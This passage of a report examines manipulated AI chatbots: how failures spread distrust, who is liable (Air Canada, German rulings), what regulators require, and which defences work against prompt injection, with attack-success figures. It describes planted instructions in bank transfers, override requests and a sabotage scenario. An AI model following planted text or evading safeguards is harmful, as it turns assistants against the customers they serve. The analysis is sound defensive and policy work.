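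Human oversight also removed the effect. People who had read about a failed algorithm rated the risk of error at 5.39 for another algorithm working alone, but 4.30 when a person would make the final decision. They had no evidence that this person would catch mistakes. An organisation could therefore regain trust by announcing human oversight, even if the overseer approved everything.

*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in four later experiments, each in a different setting. In all of them, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. Dai, Wang and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people see AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. If they are right, a company might limit the spread of distrust by showing that it has corrected the fault. The explanation by Longoni and colleagues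 would instead favour stressing how the company's system differs from others.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) reports what seems to be the opposite result. In the study, 720 people read about either a human or a chatbot assistant. In some versions, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind, and in others it followed procedure. Participants rated how likely that assistant was to act immorally, then rated either chatbot assistants or human assistants in general.

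| Rating from 1 to 7 | After ordinary behaviour | After the sabotage | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | 1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | 2.63 |
| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |

Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference in spread between chatbots and people, and describe this as being in tension with the work of Longoni and colleagues. The conflict is slight, because the rise for the whole group was larger for chatbots and the difference only narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07). On these averages, the rise for the individual chatbot was also smaller than for the individual human, although the text of the paper states the opposite. The rise for chatbots in general was 63% of the rise for the individual chatbot, compared with 31% for people.

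In their second experiment, with 684 people, the assistant had a name, and the wider groups were all AIs and all humans. This time the bad behaviour affected opinions of AIs in general but not of humans in general. The comparison was bound to favour humans, because every participant was human and knew many other humans. Both experiments also measured moral judgement, and a person who thinks AIs are more likely to behave badly may still trust one to do arithmetic.

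### From the algorithm to the institution

Longoni and colleagues report their largest gap in trust for a public body. Two hundred people read that either an algorithm or a person had failed in work to prevent child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They then rated how much they would trust the Rhode Island police department, which had done nothing wrong, if it used an algorithm or a person for such work. Trust averaged 2.52 after the algorithm's failure and 4.02 after the person's.

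A gap of 1.5 points on a seven-point scale is very large, but the failure may not have caused all of it. The researchers asked about a police department that uses an algorithm to protect children, and many people might dislike that idea even if they had not read about a failure. Every group in this study read about a failure, and the researchers did not test a version that stressed how much algorithms differ.

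In three other studies, people were also less inclined to use public services after an algorithm's failure than after a person's. On a scale from 1 (likely to apply) to 7 (unlikely), the average for disability benefits was 2.63 after a person's failure and 3.15 after an algorithm's. Among parents asked about family benefits, the averages were 2.93 and 3.97. Both groups still leaned towards applying on average, and people who really need the money have a stronger reason to apply than survey participants, who were paid 35 cents. The average crossed the midpoint only for consumer complaints, where it was 3.56 after a person's failure and 4.36 after an algorithm's.

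People seem less likely to expect a failure to recur elsewhere when they read about a brand than when they read about an algorithm. In a further study by the same team, 299 people read about miscalculated benefits and rated the chance of the same failure elsewhere. The average rating was 5.14 when they read about algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. The damage from a bank chatbot's bad answer may therefore spread to other banks' chatbots if customers attribute the answer to AI in general, but may stay with that bank if they attribute it to the bank.

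An organisation can also be harmed by offensive content it did not write. *Brands in Unsafe Places* uses data from X and six experiments to examine what happens when advertisements appear beside offensive posts, and it treats loss of trust in the brand as the main reason for consumers' reactions. It cites earlier research in which some people took the placement as an endorsement. A bank is in a worse position than an advertiser when a screenshot shows its logo above a racist remark, because its own chatbot produced the remark. However, the findings are about advertising, so they can't be used to estimate the size of the bank's loss.

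### When people know that somebody provoked it

In the studies by Mueller, Kuanr, Longoni and Manoli and their colleagues, participants read about systems that went wrong by themselves or, in the sabotage story, chose to do harm. The researchers did not tell them that anyone had manipulated the system, so the results should apply best to manipulation that the user never learns about.

Knowing about it ought to soften the reaction. Return to the new customer, who gave a 5% chance to the bank's chatbot being badly guarded. Suppose she learns that the insult came only after a prankster had spent an hour trying to get it. If a well-guarded chatbot gives way to such an effort one time in 100 and a badly guarded one gives way half the time, the probability that this one is badly guarded becomes

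(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

That is lower than the 98% for an unprovoked insult, but still far above 5%. Provocation is a partial excuse, and a weaker one when the prankster needed less effort.

A screenshot on social media should change her mind even less, because people post the bad answers and not the ordinary ones. In a million answers to polite customers, a well-guarded chatbot will produce about 10 insults and a badly guarded one about 10,000, so both will give people something to post. Someone who reacts as if she had received the insult herself is treating one selected answer as a typical one.

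A customer may have better grounds for concern if strangers can reach the chatbot through her own data. A prankster who makes a bank's chatbot swear shows only that users can misuse it. The tester who planted instructions in a two-cent transfer showed that a stranger could use the bank's assistant against a customer who had done nothing unusual. That attack produced no offensive words, but it gives customers a much better reason to trust the assistant less than the swearing does.

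To measure these differences directly, researchers could show participants the same bad answer and vary only the explanation of how it arose: an ordinary error, a user's provocation or text planted by a stranger. They would also need a control group that saw no bad answer, to measure the loss of trust itself. Each participant could then receive both good and bad advice from the same assistant, another company's assistant and a member of staff. Whether participants followed the good advice and rejected the bad would show how far the loss had spread, and whether they had become better at telling good advice from bad or only more suspicious.

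## Who is held responsible when someone provoked the output?

When a company's chatbot gives a false answer, most people blame the company, and courts have mostly done the same. But in the leading cases, the customer had asked an honest question. Courts have not yet had to decide who is responsible when a customer tricked the chatbot into its answer, or when a stranger planted the text that caused it.

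### Whom the public blames

YouGov's *Consumers hold companies responsible for AI chatbot errors* describes a survey of more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets. Asked who is most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information, 54% chose the company using it and 26% chose the chatbot's developer. Only 3% chose the customer, and another 3% said nobody was to blame.

YouGov also asked whether companies should generally be responsible for wrong information from their chatbots, and 71% said yes. That is higher than the 54% when respondents were asked who was mainly responsible, probably because they didn't have to pick one culprit here. Only slightly more people said companies should be responsible for mistakes by customer service staff (76%) and on websites (79%), so people seem to hold companies to nearly the same standard for chatbots. Agreement about chatbots ranged from 57%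 in France to 81% in Great Britain. The French were also the least likely to hold companies responsible for their websites, so they may expect less of companies in general.

The 3% of people who blamed the customer tell us little about manipulation, because the question did not suggest that the customer had caused the error. If YouGov had described a prankster who spent an hour getting a false answer, many more people would presumably have blamed the prankster.

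People also accept some responsibility for checking what chatbots tell them. F-Secure, which sells security software, surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK for its *Consumer AI survey April 2026* (2026). It found that 89.5% felt responsible for checking the answers, but 35.5% rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. The survey asked about general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Someone may well think they should check ChatGPT's answers and still expect their bank to stand by what its chatbot tells them.

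### Blaming the customer

Companies sometimes blame their users, as Musk did over Grok and Microsoft partly did over Tay. *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures* (Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues, 2025) tested how the public reacts when a company denies responsibility and blames customers for misusing its chatbot.

In the main experiment, 586 Americans read a news story about a fictitious airline whose chatbot had failed. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. Participants then read a reply in which the airline denied responsibility and blamed customers, with or without expressing empathy. They rated the airline's reputation from 1 to 7.

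| Airline's reply | Story blamed customers | Story blamed someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Denial with empathy | 4.28 | 4.29 |
| Denial without empathy | 3.96 | 3.46 |

The paper labels the groups inconsistently. Its method section compares stories that blamed the airline with all the others, but its results compare stories that blamed customers with all the others. The table uses the labels from the results, which fit the paper's conclusion better.

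Empathy helped most when the news story had not blamed customers, raising the airline's score by 0.83 points, compared with 0.32 when the story and the airline both blamed them. The airline scored lowest when it issued a denial that contradicted the story and showed no empathy.

Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that a denial with empathy can significantly reduce damage to a company's reputation, but their experiment shows only that it does better than a denial without empathy. The airline didn't apologise or accept responsibility in any version, so the results can't show whether blaming customers works better than admitting fault. No participants rated the airline before the failure, or after it without seeing a reply, so the size of the damage is unknown.

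The experiment also raises a problem for calibrated trust. The airline gained from sounding sympathetic whether or not customers had misused its chatbot. A real company could benefit in the same way by falsely accusing customers of misuse, and the public could not check the accusation unless the company released its records of the conversation.

### Apologies and corrections

A chatbot can apologise or correct itself within the conversation, long before its operator issues a statement. In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people saw a fictional user point out three kinds of mistake: a sexist career suggestion, an invented reference and a wrong reservation time. For each mistake, participants compared three apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred from each pair: a bare "I'm sorry", one that explained the cause and one that expressed empathy.

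People generally preferred the apology that explained the mistake, but they preferred the empathetic one after the sexist suggestion and had no clear preference after the invented reference. These preferences may not match changes in trust. The chatbot also fixed the mistake every time, so the study can't show whether a good apology makes up for a failed repair.

If someone has manipulated an assistant, a sincere-sounding explanation from it could mislead. For example, if a stranger has planted text in a bank transfer, the assistant may be unable to identify why it gave a false answer, and an explanation that blames its training data would also be false.

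*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) compared three sources of correction for a chatbot's false claim. The 120 participants chatted for about 15 minutes with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which made a false health claim, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction came later from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

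| Who corrected the claim | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally well, but people thought more highly of Drew when it corrected itself. Sen and Lee say that self-correction avoided damaging the chatbot's credibility. This claim goes beyond their data, because they did not measure trust before the error or include a group whose chatbot made no error. The reported statistics also imply that the trust comparison used 102 people, not 120.

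Together, these two studies suggest that a company should let its chatbot admit an ordinary mistake and, where it can, explain it, but neither study involved manipulation. When someone has manipulated the chatbot, its own correction may be less reliable than one from outside, because the planted text may still be influencing it, as it often did in the medical tests. A hospital whose chatbot has been manipulated should have a member of staff send the correction, even if patients end up trusting the chatbot less, which would be appropriate.

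### The Air Canada ruling

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told him that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied for the reduction and was refused.

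The tribunal found all five elements of negligent misrepresentation. The company owed the customer a duty of care, made a false or misleading statement and did so negligently. The customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost something as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

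Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and would have paid 979.48 at the reduced fare, so the damages were

1,630.36 − 979.48 = 650.88 dollars

Interest and fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars. The decision is famous but has limited weight as a precedent, because the tribunal's decisions do not bind the courts and Air Canada put up a weak defence. The airline relied on contract terms without supplying them and gave no information about how its chatbot worked.

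A home warranty company in Utah tried a similar argument after its chatbot promised a customer $3,000. The company admitted the mistake but denied legal responsibility. According to ConsumerAffairs' *To err is human, also chatbotful*, it paid after a television station alerted the state's consumer protection agency. No court ruled on the argument.

### The German rulings

German courts have gone into more detail. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Its chatbot had said they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, but neither had the qualification.

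Aesthetify said that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from the company's own material, which contained no such claim. The court answered that the chatbot was a technical tool under the company's control. Aesthetify had shown that control after a consumer association complained, when it stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court also rejected the argument that customers know chatbots make mistakes. In its view, many people trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer mistakes than humans.

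The court banned the claims and ordered the company to pay €260 towards the association's costs. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final in June 2026, and permission had been granted to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

On 28 May, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), granted a publisher an injunction against Google. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, confirmed that the publisher was known for dishonest practices. It had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies.

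Search engines normally have to act only after someone reports clearly unlawful material on another site. The Munich court held that this protection did not cover the summary, because Google's AI had written new statements that none of the linked pages contained. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court replied that being able to check a false statement does not usually free its author from liability. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports that Google said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal.

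A Berlin court decided differently on 1 June, in a trademark case about AI Overviews that pointed users to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. It did not treat the text as Google's own commercial use of the trademarks. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two cases, argues that the rulings need not conflict, because the Berlin summaries stayed close to the linked pages while the Munich one added new claims.

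In September 2025, a Hamburg court barred xAI from spreading a false statement that Grok had posted about Campact, a German campaign group. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court held xAI liable because the company operated the Grok account and had adopted the statement as its own by publishing it there. xAI offered no evidence that the statement was true.

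### If the customer had tricked the chatbot

The Hamm court left open whether a company is also liable for false answers that a user provokes with a slanted question. It did not have to decide this because the questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral.

The search in the Munich case was more suggestive, since it included the word "scam". The court still ruled against Google, but the case is weak evidence about responsibility for manipulated output, because Google's own autocomplete had proposed the word.

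A 2025 copyright ruling in Munich dealt more directly with provoked output. The court held the operators of a language model responsible for output that infringed copyright. It accepted that control over the output can pass to a user who provokes it, but found that simple prompts were not enough to shift that control. That case also went to appeal, and copyright law may differ from the law on false statements.

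The rest is inference, but responsibility probably depends on who suffers the loss. Suppose a passenger tricks an airline's chatbot into promising a ticket for one dollar, then demands the ticket. Under the Canadian test the claim should fail, because nobody can reasonably rely on a promise he knows he obtained by trickery. The airline would not need to argue that the chatbot was a separate person.

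Cases are harder when customers influence the answer without meaning to. A grieving passenger might write, "I can claim the discount afterwards, can't I?", and a sycophantic model may agree. The wording helped to cause the error, but the passenger has done nothing dishonest and has no reason to doubt the answer. A sensible rule would therefore base responsibility on whether the customer knew, or should have known, that the answer was unreliable. If any influence from the wording excused the company, customers could lose their protection just by phrasing a question in a normal way.

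Suppose instead that a prankster gets a bank's chatbot to accuse a rival bank of fraud. The rival did not provoke the accusation. The Munich court applied a rule that an injunction requires no fault, so provocation would probably be a weaker defence against an injunction than against a claim for damages. But if only the prankster saw the answer, the harm begins when he posts the screenshot, and he is then the one spreading the accusation. Grok, by contrast, replies in public under xAI's account, so a provoked answer reaches other readers at once.

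A customer whose assistant reads text planted by a stranger has the strongest claim. If the customer in Blue41's test of a banking assistant had lost money to the false login request, the customer's reliance on it would have been at least as reasonable as Moffatt's. The outcome would depend on whether the bank had taken reasonable care.

The bank could argue that a criminal caused the loss, but part of the Hamm ruling would count against that argument. The judges said that, even under a more lenient test, Aesthetify should have foreseen both the question about qualifications and the risk of a wrong answer, and could easily have prevented such an answer. Prompt injection has topped OWASP's list of risks for three years, so a bank could hardly call it unforeseeable. The bank could more fairly argue that it had no easy fix, since a word filter can stop a chatbot from claiming one particular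 qualification but no comparable measure stops every planted instruction.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a 2025 California law, AB 316, that covers anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system. Under the law, a defendant sued for harm can't argue in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, but it can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. A company could therefore still argue that a user's manipulation caused the harm.

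### What regulators require

A court usually looks at one harmful answer after the event, while a regulator can require protection in advance. The most direct rule, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Examples in the article include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err.

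This wording seems to cover text that a stranger plants in a document. It less clearly covers a customer who talks a chatbot into swearing, because the company has authorised him to use the chatbot. The article's more general duty of robustness, which covers faults that arise when a system interacts with people, may fit his case better.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's association, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes credit assessment and the second includes medical devices.

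Most customer service chatbots are in neither group. Article 15 would probably not have covered the chatbots of DPD or Air Canada even if it had been in force. A bank's system is high-risk if it assesses a person's creditworthiness, but not merely because it answers questions about card payments. But since August 2025, the Act has also required the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack and document the tests.

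The 2026 amendment also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, eleven months after Grok's edited pictures of women and children appeared.

A person harmed by a chatbot can't claim compensation under the Act. LG München I noted that the Act itself only lets them complain to the supervising authority, in addition to any remedies other laws provide.

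Health and financial regulators rely mostly on general duties. In the US, makers of internet-connected medical devices must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing security weaknesses. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices included data poisoning and model evasion among the threats manufacturers should consider. But these rules cover medical devices, and a general chatbot usually isn't one, even if people ask it about their health.

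Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to manage and test their IT risks, including those from outside suppliers. FINRA, which supervises US brokerage firms, told its members in June 2024 that its existing rules apply to their use of generative AI, as with any other technology. A bank therefore can't hand its regulatory duties to the company that supplies its model.

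These rules require companies to manage the risk, but they set no maximum attack success rate. A bank could meet its duty to test its systems without measuring how often planted text gets through, unless its supervisor asks for that measurement.

### Should the manipulator pay?

The manipulator usually has the clearest moral responsibility. A fraudster who plants a false login request intends the theft, while the bank and the maker of its model do not. The fraudster should also pay for the harm because only the fraudster could have prevented it by doing nothing.

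The difficulty is collecting the money. Many fraudsters work abroad under false names, and an anonymous forum comment may lead nowhere. With invented numbers, if a victim has lost £10,000 and there is a 5% chance of finding an attacker who can pay, the claim is worth

0.05 × £10,000 = £500

before any legal costs. A rule that made only the manipulator liable would leave most victims with their losses.

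People who manipulate chatbots also differ in intent. Ashley Beauchamp was a frustrated customer playing with DPD's chatbot, while security researchers manipulate chatbots to report weaknesses. Holding people liable for every successful manipulation would discourage useful testing and criticism. A better rule would hold them liable only if they intended to deceive or harm someone.

### Should the operator pay?

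The operator decides to deploy the chatbot, profits from it and chooses what it can read and do. It also holds the records that show whether a customer tricked the system. Many legal systems judge carelessness partly by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A defendant is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a bank expects planted messages to cost its customers £40,000 a year, and a confirmation step would prevent half of that for £5,000. The bank would save its customers £20,000 at a quarter of the price, so leaving the step out would be careless.

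This test also leads to the most serious objection to making the operator pay for everything, which is that some attacks will succeed even against a bank that has taken every worthwhile precaution. A small clinic that had to pay regardless might withdraw a useful assistant. DLA Piper suggests that courts may be moving towards what is in effect strict liability, where an operator is liable even if it was not careless. The Air Canada ruling does not go that far, because the tribunal found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care.

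If liability requires carelessness, though, an honest customer of a careful bank bears the whole loss. The bank can spread such losses much more easily. Ten losses of £1,000 shared among a million customers come to one penny per customer. That is a good reason to make banks compensate honest customers even when the bank has done nothing wrong. Clinics and other small operators have fewer customers to share the cost, which is a good reason to keep the carelessness test for them. Customers who manipulated the chatbot themselves should get nothing under either rule.

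### Should the developer pay?

The company that makes the model can fix a weakness for thousands of operators at once. Operators can't retrain the model and often can't inspect it. FAR.AI's cost estimates showed how much easier some models are to break than others, and liability would give the makers of the weaker ones a reason to improve them.

New EU rules on product liability strengthen this case for some victims. They apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and count software as a product. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the maker can't reduce its liability by pointing to the third party. A patient injured after an attacker manipulates a medical AI assistant might therefore have a claim against the assistant's maker. The rules don't cover purely financial losses, so a customer who sends money to a fraudster would need another legal basis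 for a claim.

However, the developer often can't tell whether a request for a letter about a frozen account comes from a bank or a fraudster. If it had to pay for every fraud, it could protect itself by refusing both. Operators' choices may also affect the result, as the gap between Copilot and ChatGPT in the health tests suggests. A developer that releases an open model has even less control, because it usually can't change or withdraw downloaded copies.

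It makes more sense to hold the developer liable for weaknesses that it knew about, or should have found by testing, and that it could have reduced without making the model much less useful. Victims would struggle to prove this because the developer holds most of the evidence. An operator that has compensated its customers is better placed to pursue the claim, if its contract allows it. A large bank can negotiate for that right, but a small clinic will usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

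## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most dependable defences limit what a manipulated model can do, for example by restricting which records it can open and where it can send messages. Training and filters make manipulation succeed less often. By 2026 they had made planted text much less effective against some models, but attackers who could adapt still succeeded. Most defences also have drawbacks, usually extra work for staff or refusals of legitimate requests.

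### Training the model

Refusal training works wherever the model runs, including inside a dishonest developer's app, without the operator having to do anything. It fails most easily when a request looks innocent, such as one for a courteous letter about a frozen account.

Developers also train models to prioritise some instructions over others. They create conversations in which instructions conflict. For example, the system prompt limits the model to discussing card payments, but the user tells it to ignore that limit, or a retrieved document contains a command to recommend a product. The training rewards the model for putting the operator's instructions above the user's, and for treating commands in retrieved documents as information. With enough examples, the model tends to do the same in conflicts that were not in its training.

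*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones in the company's own tests. One direct injection in 10,000 succeeded, compared with about one indirect injection in 35. Indirect injections, which are planted in text the model reads, may be harder to resist because the model has to pay close attention to a document to answer questions about it.

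Ranking instructions doesn't stop a fraudster who asks a general chatbot for a phishing email, because no higher instruction forbids it. It may even help a dishonest developer, because the model has learned to obey the system prompt, where the developer puts the malicious instructions. Refusal training is the only defence in that case, and in the 2025 test of chatbots built to give false health information, it failed completely in four models out of five.

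### A one-line warning

Few operators can retrain a model, but most can add a sentence to its instructions. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) measured how much such a sentence helps. They wrote 300 patient cases, each with one fabricated test, symptom or disease, and had physicians check them. One fabricated laboratory test, according to HealthDay, was called "serum neurostatin".

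Six models gave 5,400 answers in total to the cases under three conditions: default settings, a one-line warning that the information might be inaccurate, and a temperature of zero. An answer counted as an error if it endorsed the fabricated detail, elaborated on it or treated it as valid, according to Medical Economics' *AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (2025).

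| Model | Errors without the warning | Errors with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all six | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best performer | 53% | 23% |

Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, says in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* that the warning cut errors "nearly in half". GPT-4o's errors fell by more than that, but the average across models fell by only a third, and with the warning the models accepted more than two in five of the false details.

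The study probably makes the warning look somewhat better than it is. An answer that never mentioned the fabricated detail counted as correct, although a doctor who had mistyped the name of a test would want to be told about the mistake. Every case contained a false detail, so the results can't show whether the warning also makes a model treat a real but rare disease as suspect. An attacker could also plant instructions to ignore the warning, which none of the cases included.

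A later study led by Mount Sinai tested reminders against unsafe instructions instead of false details. The reminders encouraged models to check or escalate requests that conflicted with safety. Nordqvist (2026), in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, reports that 20 open models chose a harmful action in 16.6% of answers without a reminder and 10.1% with one. The reminders helped 19 of the 20 models. The more than 10 million answers came from only 601 multiple-choice cases.

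*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* cites what seems to be the same study as finding that social pressure raised harmful decisions from 9.6% to 16%. If the figures are comparable, the reminders left the models about as unsafe under pressure as they had been without it. A reminder is so easy to add that a hospital should probably use one anyway, but the hospital needs other protection too.

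### Filters and false alarms

A classifier scores each text, and the system blocks or flags any text that scores above a threshold the company sets. A lower threshold catches more attacks, but it also blocks or flags more texts from innocent people.

Filters can check the material a model reads and the actions it is about to take, as well as the user's request and the model's answer. In many of its products, Anthropic runs probes that inspect material from web pages, files and other tools before the model acts on it. Some products add an "auto mode", in which a second classifier can block a dangerous action before the model takes it, so planted text has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

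Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a bank's chatbot has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 malicious conversations

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 innocent conversations

The share of flags that are right is therefore

950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

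Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 attacks, the share would still be about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%, though a stricter threshold for flagging would probably let more attacks through.

If the bank blocks every flagged conversation, it turns away more than ten innocent customers for each malicious one. If staff read them all at two minutes each, they need about 365 hours. Running a second classifier on only the flagged conversations takes less staff time. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, about 903 malicious and 100 innocent conversations remain, and 90% of the flags are right. In practice the mistakes will overlap, since something like a novelist's scene about a swindler could easily trigger both classifiers.

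### Limiting what the model can do

An operator can also assume that some manipulation will succeed and try to limit the damage. The first step is to keep untrusted text away from the model's tools. Microsoft marks such text with a technique called spotlighting, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, but this still depends on the model responding correctly to the marks.

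A stricter design uses two models. The first reads the untrusted text but has no tools, and ordinary software accepts only a fixed type of answer from it, such as a date or an amount. The second can use tools but never receives the original text. A planted instruction could then produce a wrong date, but it could not make the second model send an email. But the assistant can no longer handle a request such as "do what my landlord asks in this message". The bank in the two-cent test could have gone further and left payment descriptions out of the prompt, but customers could not then have asked the assistant what a payment was for.

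Narrow scope also protects against pranksters. A delivery chatbot that could only choose between approved answers could not have written a poem about DPD, but it would have been less useful to customers with unusual problems. For systems that can act, Goh and colleagues recommend least privilege, which means giving the model only the data and functions its task requires. Software outside the model checks each action against a list of permitted ones. They also advise keeping each patient's conversation history separate so that one patient can't extract another's.

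Similar software can remove links that lead outside the bank's website and stop the assistant from messaging new recipients. This would block a link to a fake login page, but not a false warning about a medicine.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a check outside the model can be valuable. An automated attacker tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences, adapting over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Application code that checked each answer before the user received it leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks. The code could search for a known secret, but no such search can recognise every piece of bad medical advice.

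Goh and colleagues propose human review as the last stage, and people can judge some things that software can't. If an assistant drafts 300 sets of discharge instructions a day and each takes three minutes to check, clinicians spend 15 hours a day on review. A reviewer who has approved 299 good drafts may also barely read the next one. Review is therefore best kept for actions that could do serious harm, and it is too slow for most live chat.

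Account monitoring looks for patterns across conversations. One request for a letter about a frozen account is unremarkable, but a user who requests the same letter in the names of nine banks in an afternoon is suspicious. The company can then suspend the account, but the fraudster can open another, so suspension mainly adds delay and expense. Monitoring also means that software, and sometimes staff, examine the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong.

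The table matches these defences to the four attackers from the bank example.

| Defence | Fraudster using a general chatbot | Prankster using the bank's chatbot | Dishonest developer | Stranger planting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Partly | Partly | Partly | Only if the result looks harmful |
| Ranking instructions | No | Partly | No, and may help the attacker | Partly |
| Classifiers | Partly | Partly | Only if the model's maker runs them | Partly |
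| Separating text from actions | No | No | No | Yes, for actions |
| Narrow scope | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Limits on messages and links | No | Little | No | Yes, for links and messages |
| Human review | Rarely | Only before publication or action | No | Yes, if the reviewer notices |
| Account monitoring | Yes, after repeated misuse | Partly | Yes, by the model's maker | Rarely, because the account is the victim's |

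A bank controls most of the defences against planted text and pranksters. It can do little about fraudsters, because they use other companies' chatbots, and neither the bank nor an AI company can stop a fraudster who runs an open model on their own computer.

### How well models resisted attack in 2026

A test with fixed attacks measures resistance to methods that the developer may already know. A test with an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack after each failure, is harder to pass and usually more informative, because real attackers can also learn from failure.

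In July 2026, Anthropic published both kinds of result for Claude Opus 5. The fixed test used 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. In the other tests, attackers had up to 200 attempts per scenario in coding and computer use, and ten in the browser. The figures are for the model with extended reasoning on.

| Test | Attacker | Successful attempts, model alone | Successful attempts, extra safeguards | Scenarios broken, alone and with safeguards |
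|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed tasks, 28 scenarios | Fixed attacks | 0.2% | Not tested | Not given |
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Adapted to earlier models | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13, then 4 |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Adaptive | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1, then 1 |
| Web browser, 129 scenarios | Adaptive, by professional testers | 3.70% | 0% | 11, then 0 |

The success rate per attempt can mislead on its own. In the coding tests, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but a third of the scenarios had at least one successful attempt. Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real life because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target system and risks detection with every attempt.

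The browser result is the most encouraging. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts it with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Both could be right, because zero broken scenarios out of 129 is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are independent and typical of real use. The test counted only attacks, so it doesn't show how many legitimate actions auto mode would have blocked.

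In the browser, safeguards around the model mattered more than the choice of model. Without them, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time on the older Opus 4.8 and 29.7% on Mythos 5. With auto mode, the rates were 0.08% and zero. Anthropic reports that its original browser safeguards only reduced the attack success rate on Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4%.

Resistance varied just as much between tasks. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment in February 2026. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts had a 78.6% chance of success, or 57.1% with safeguards. A bank therefore can't assume that a good score in coding applies to an assistant that reads customers' emails.

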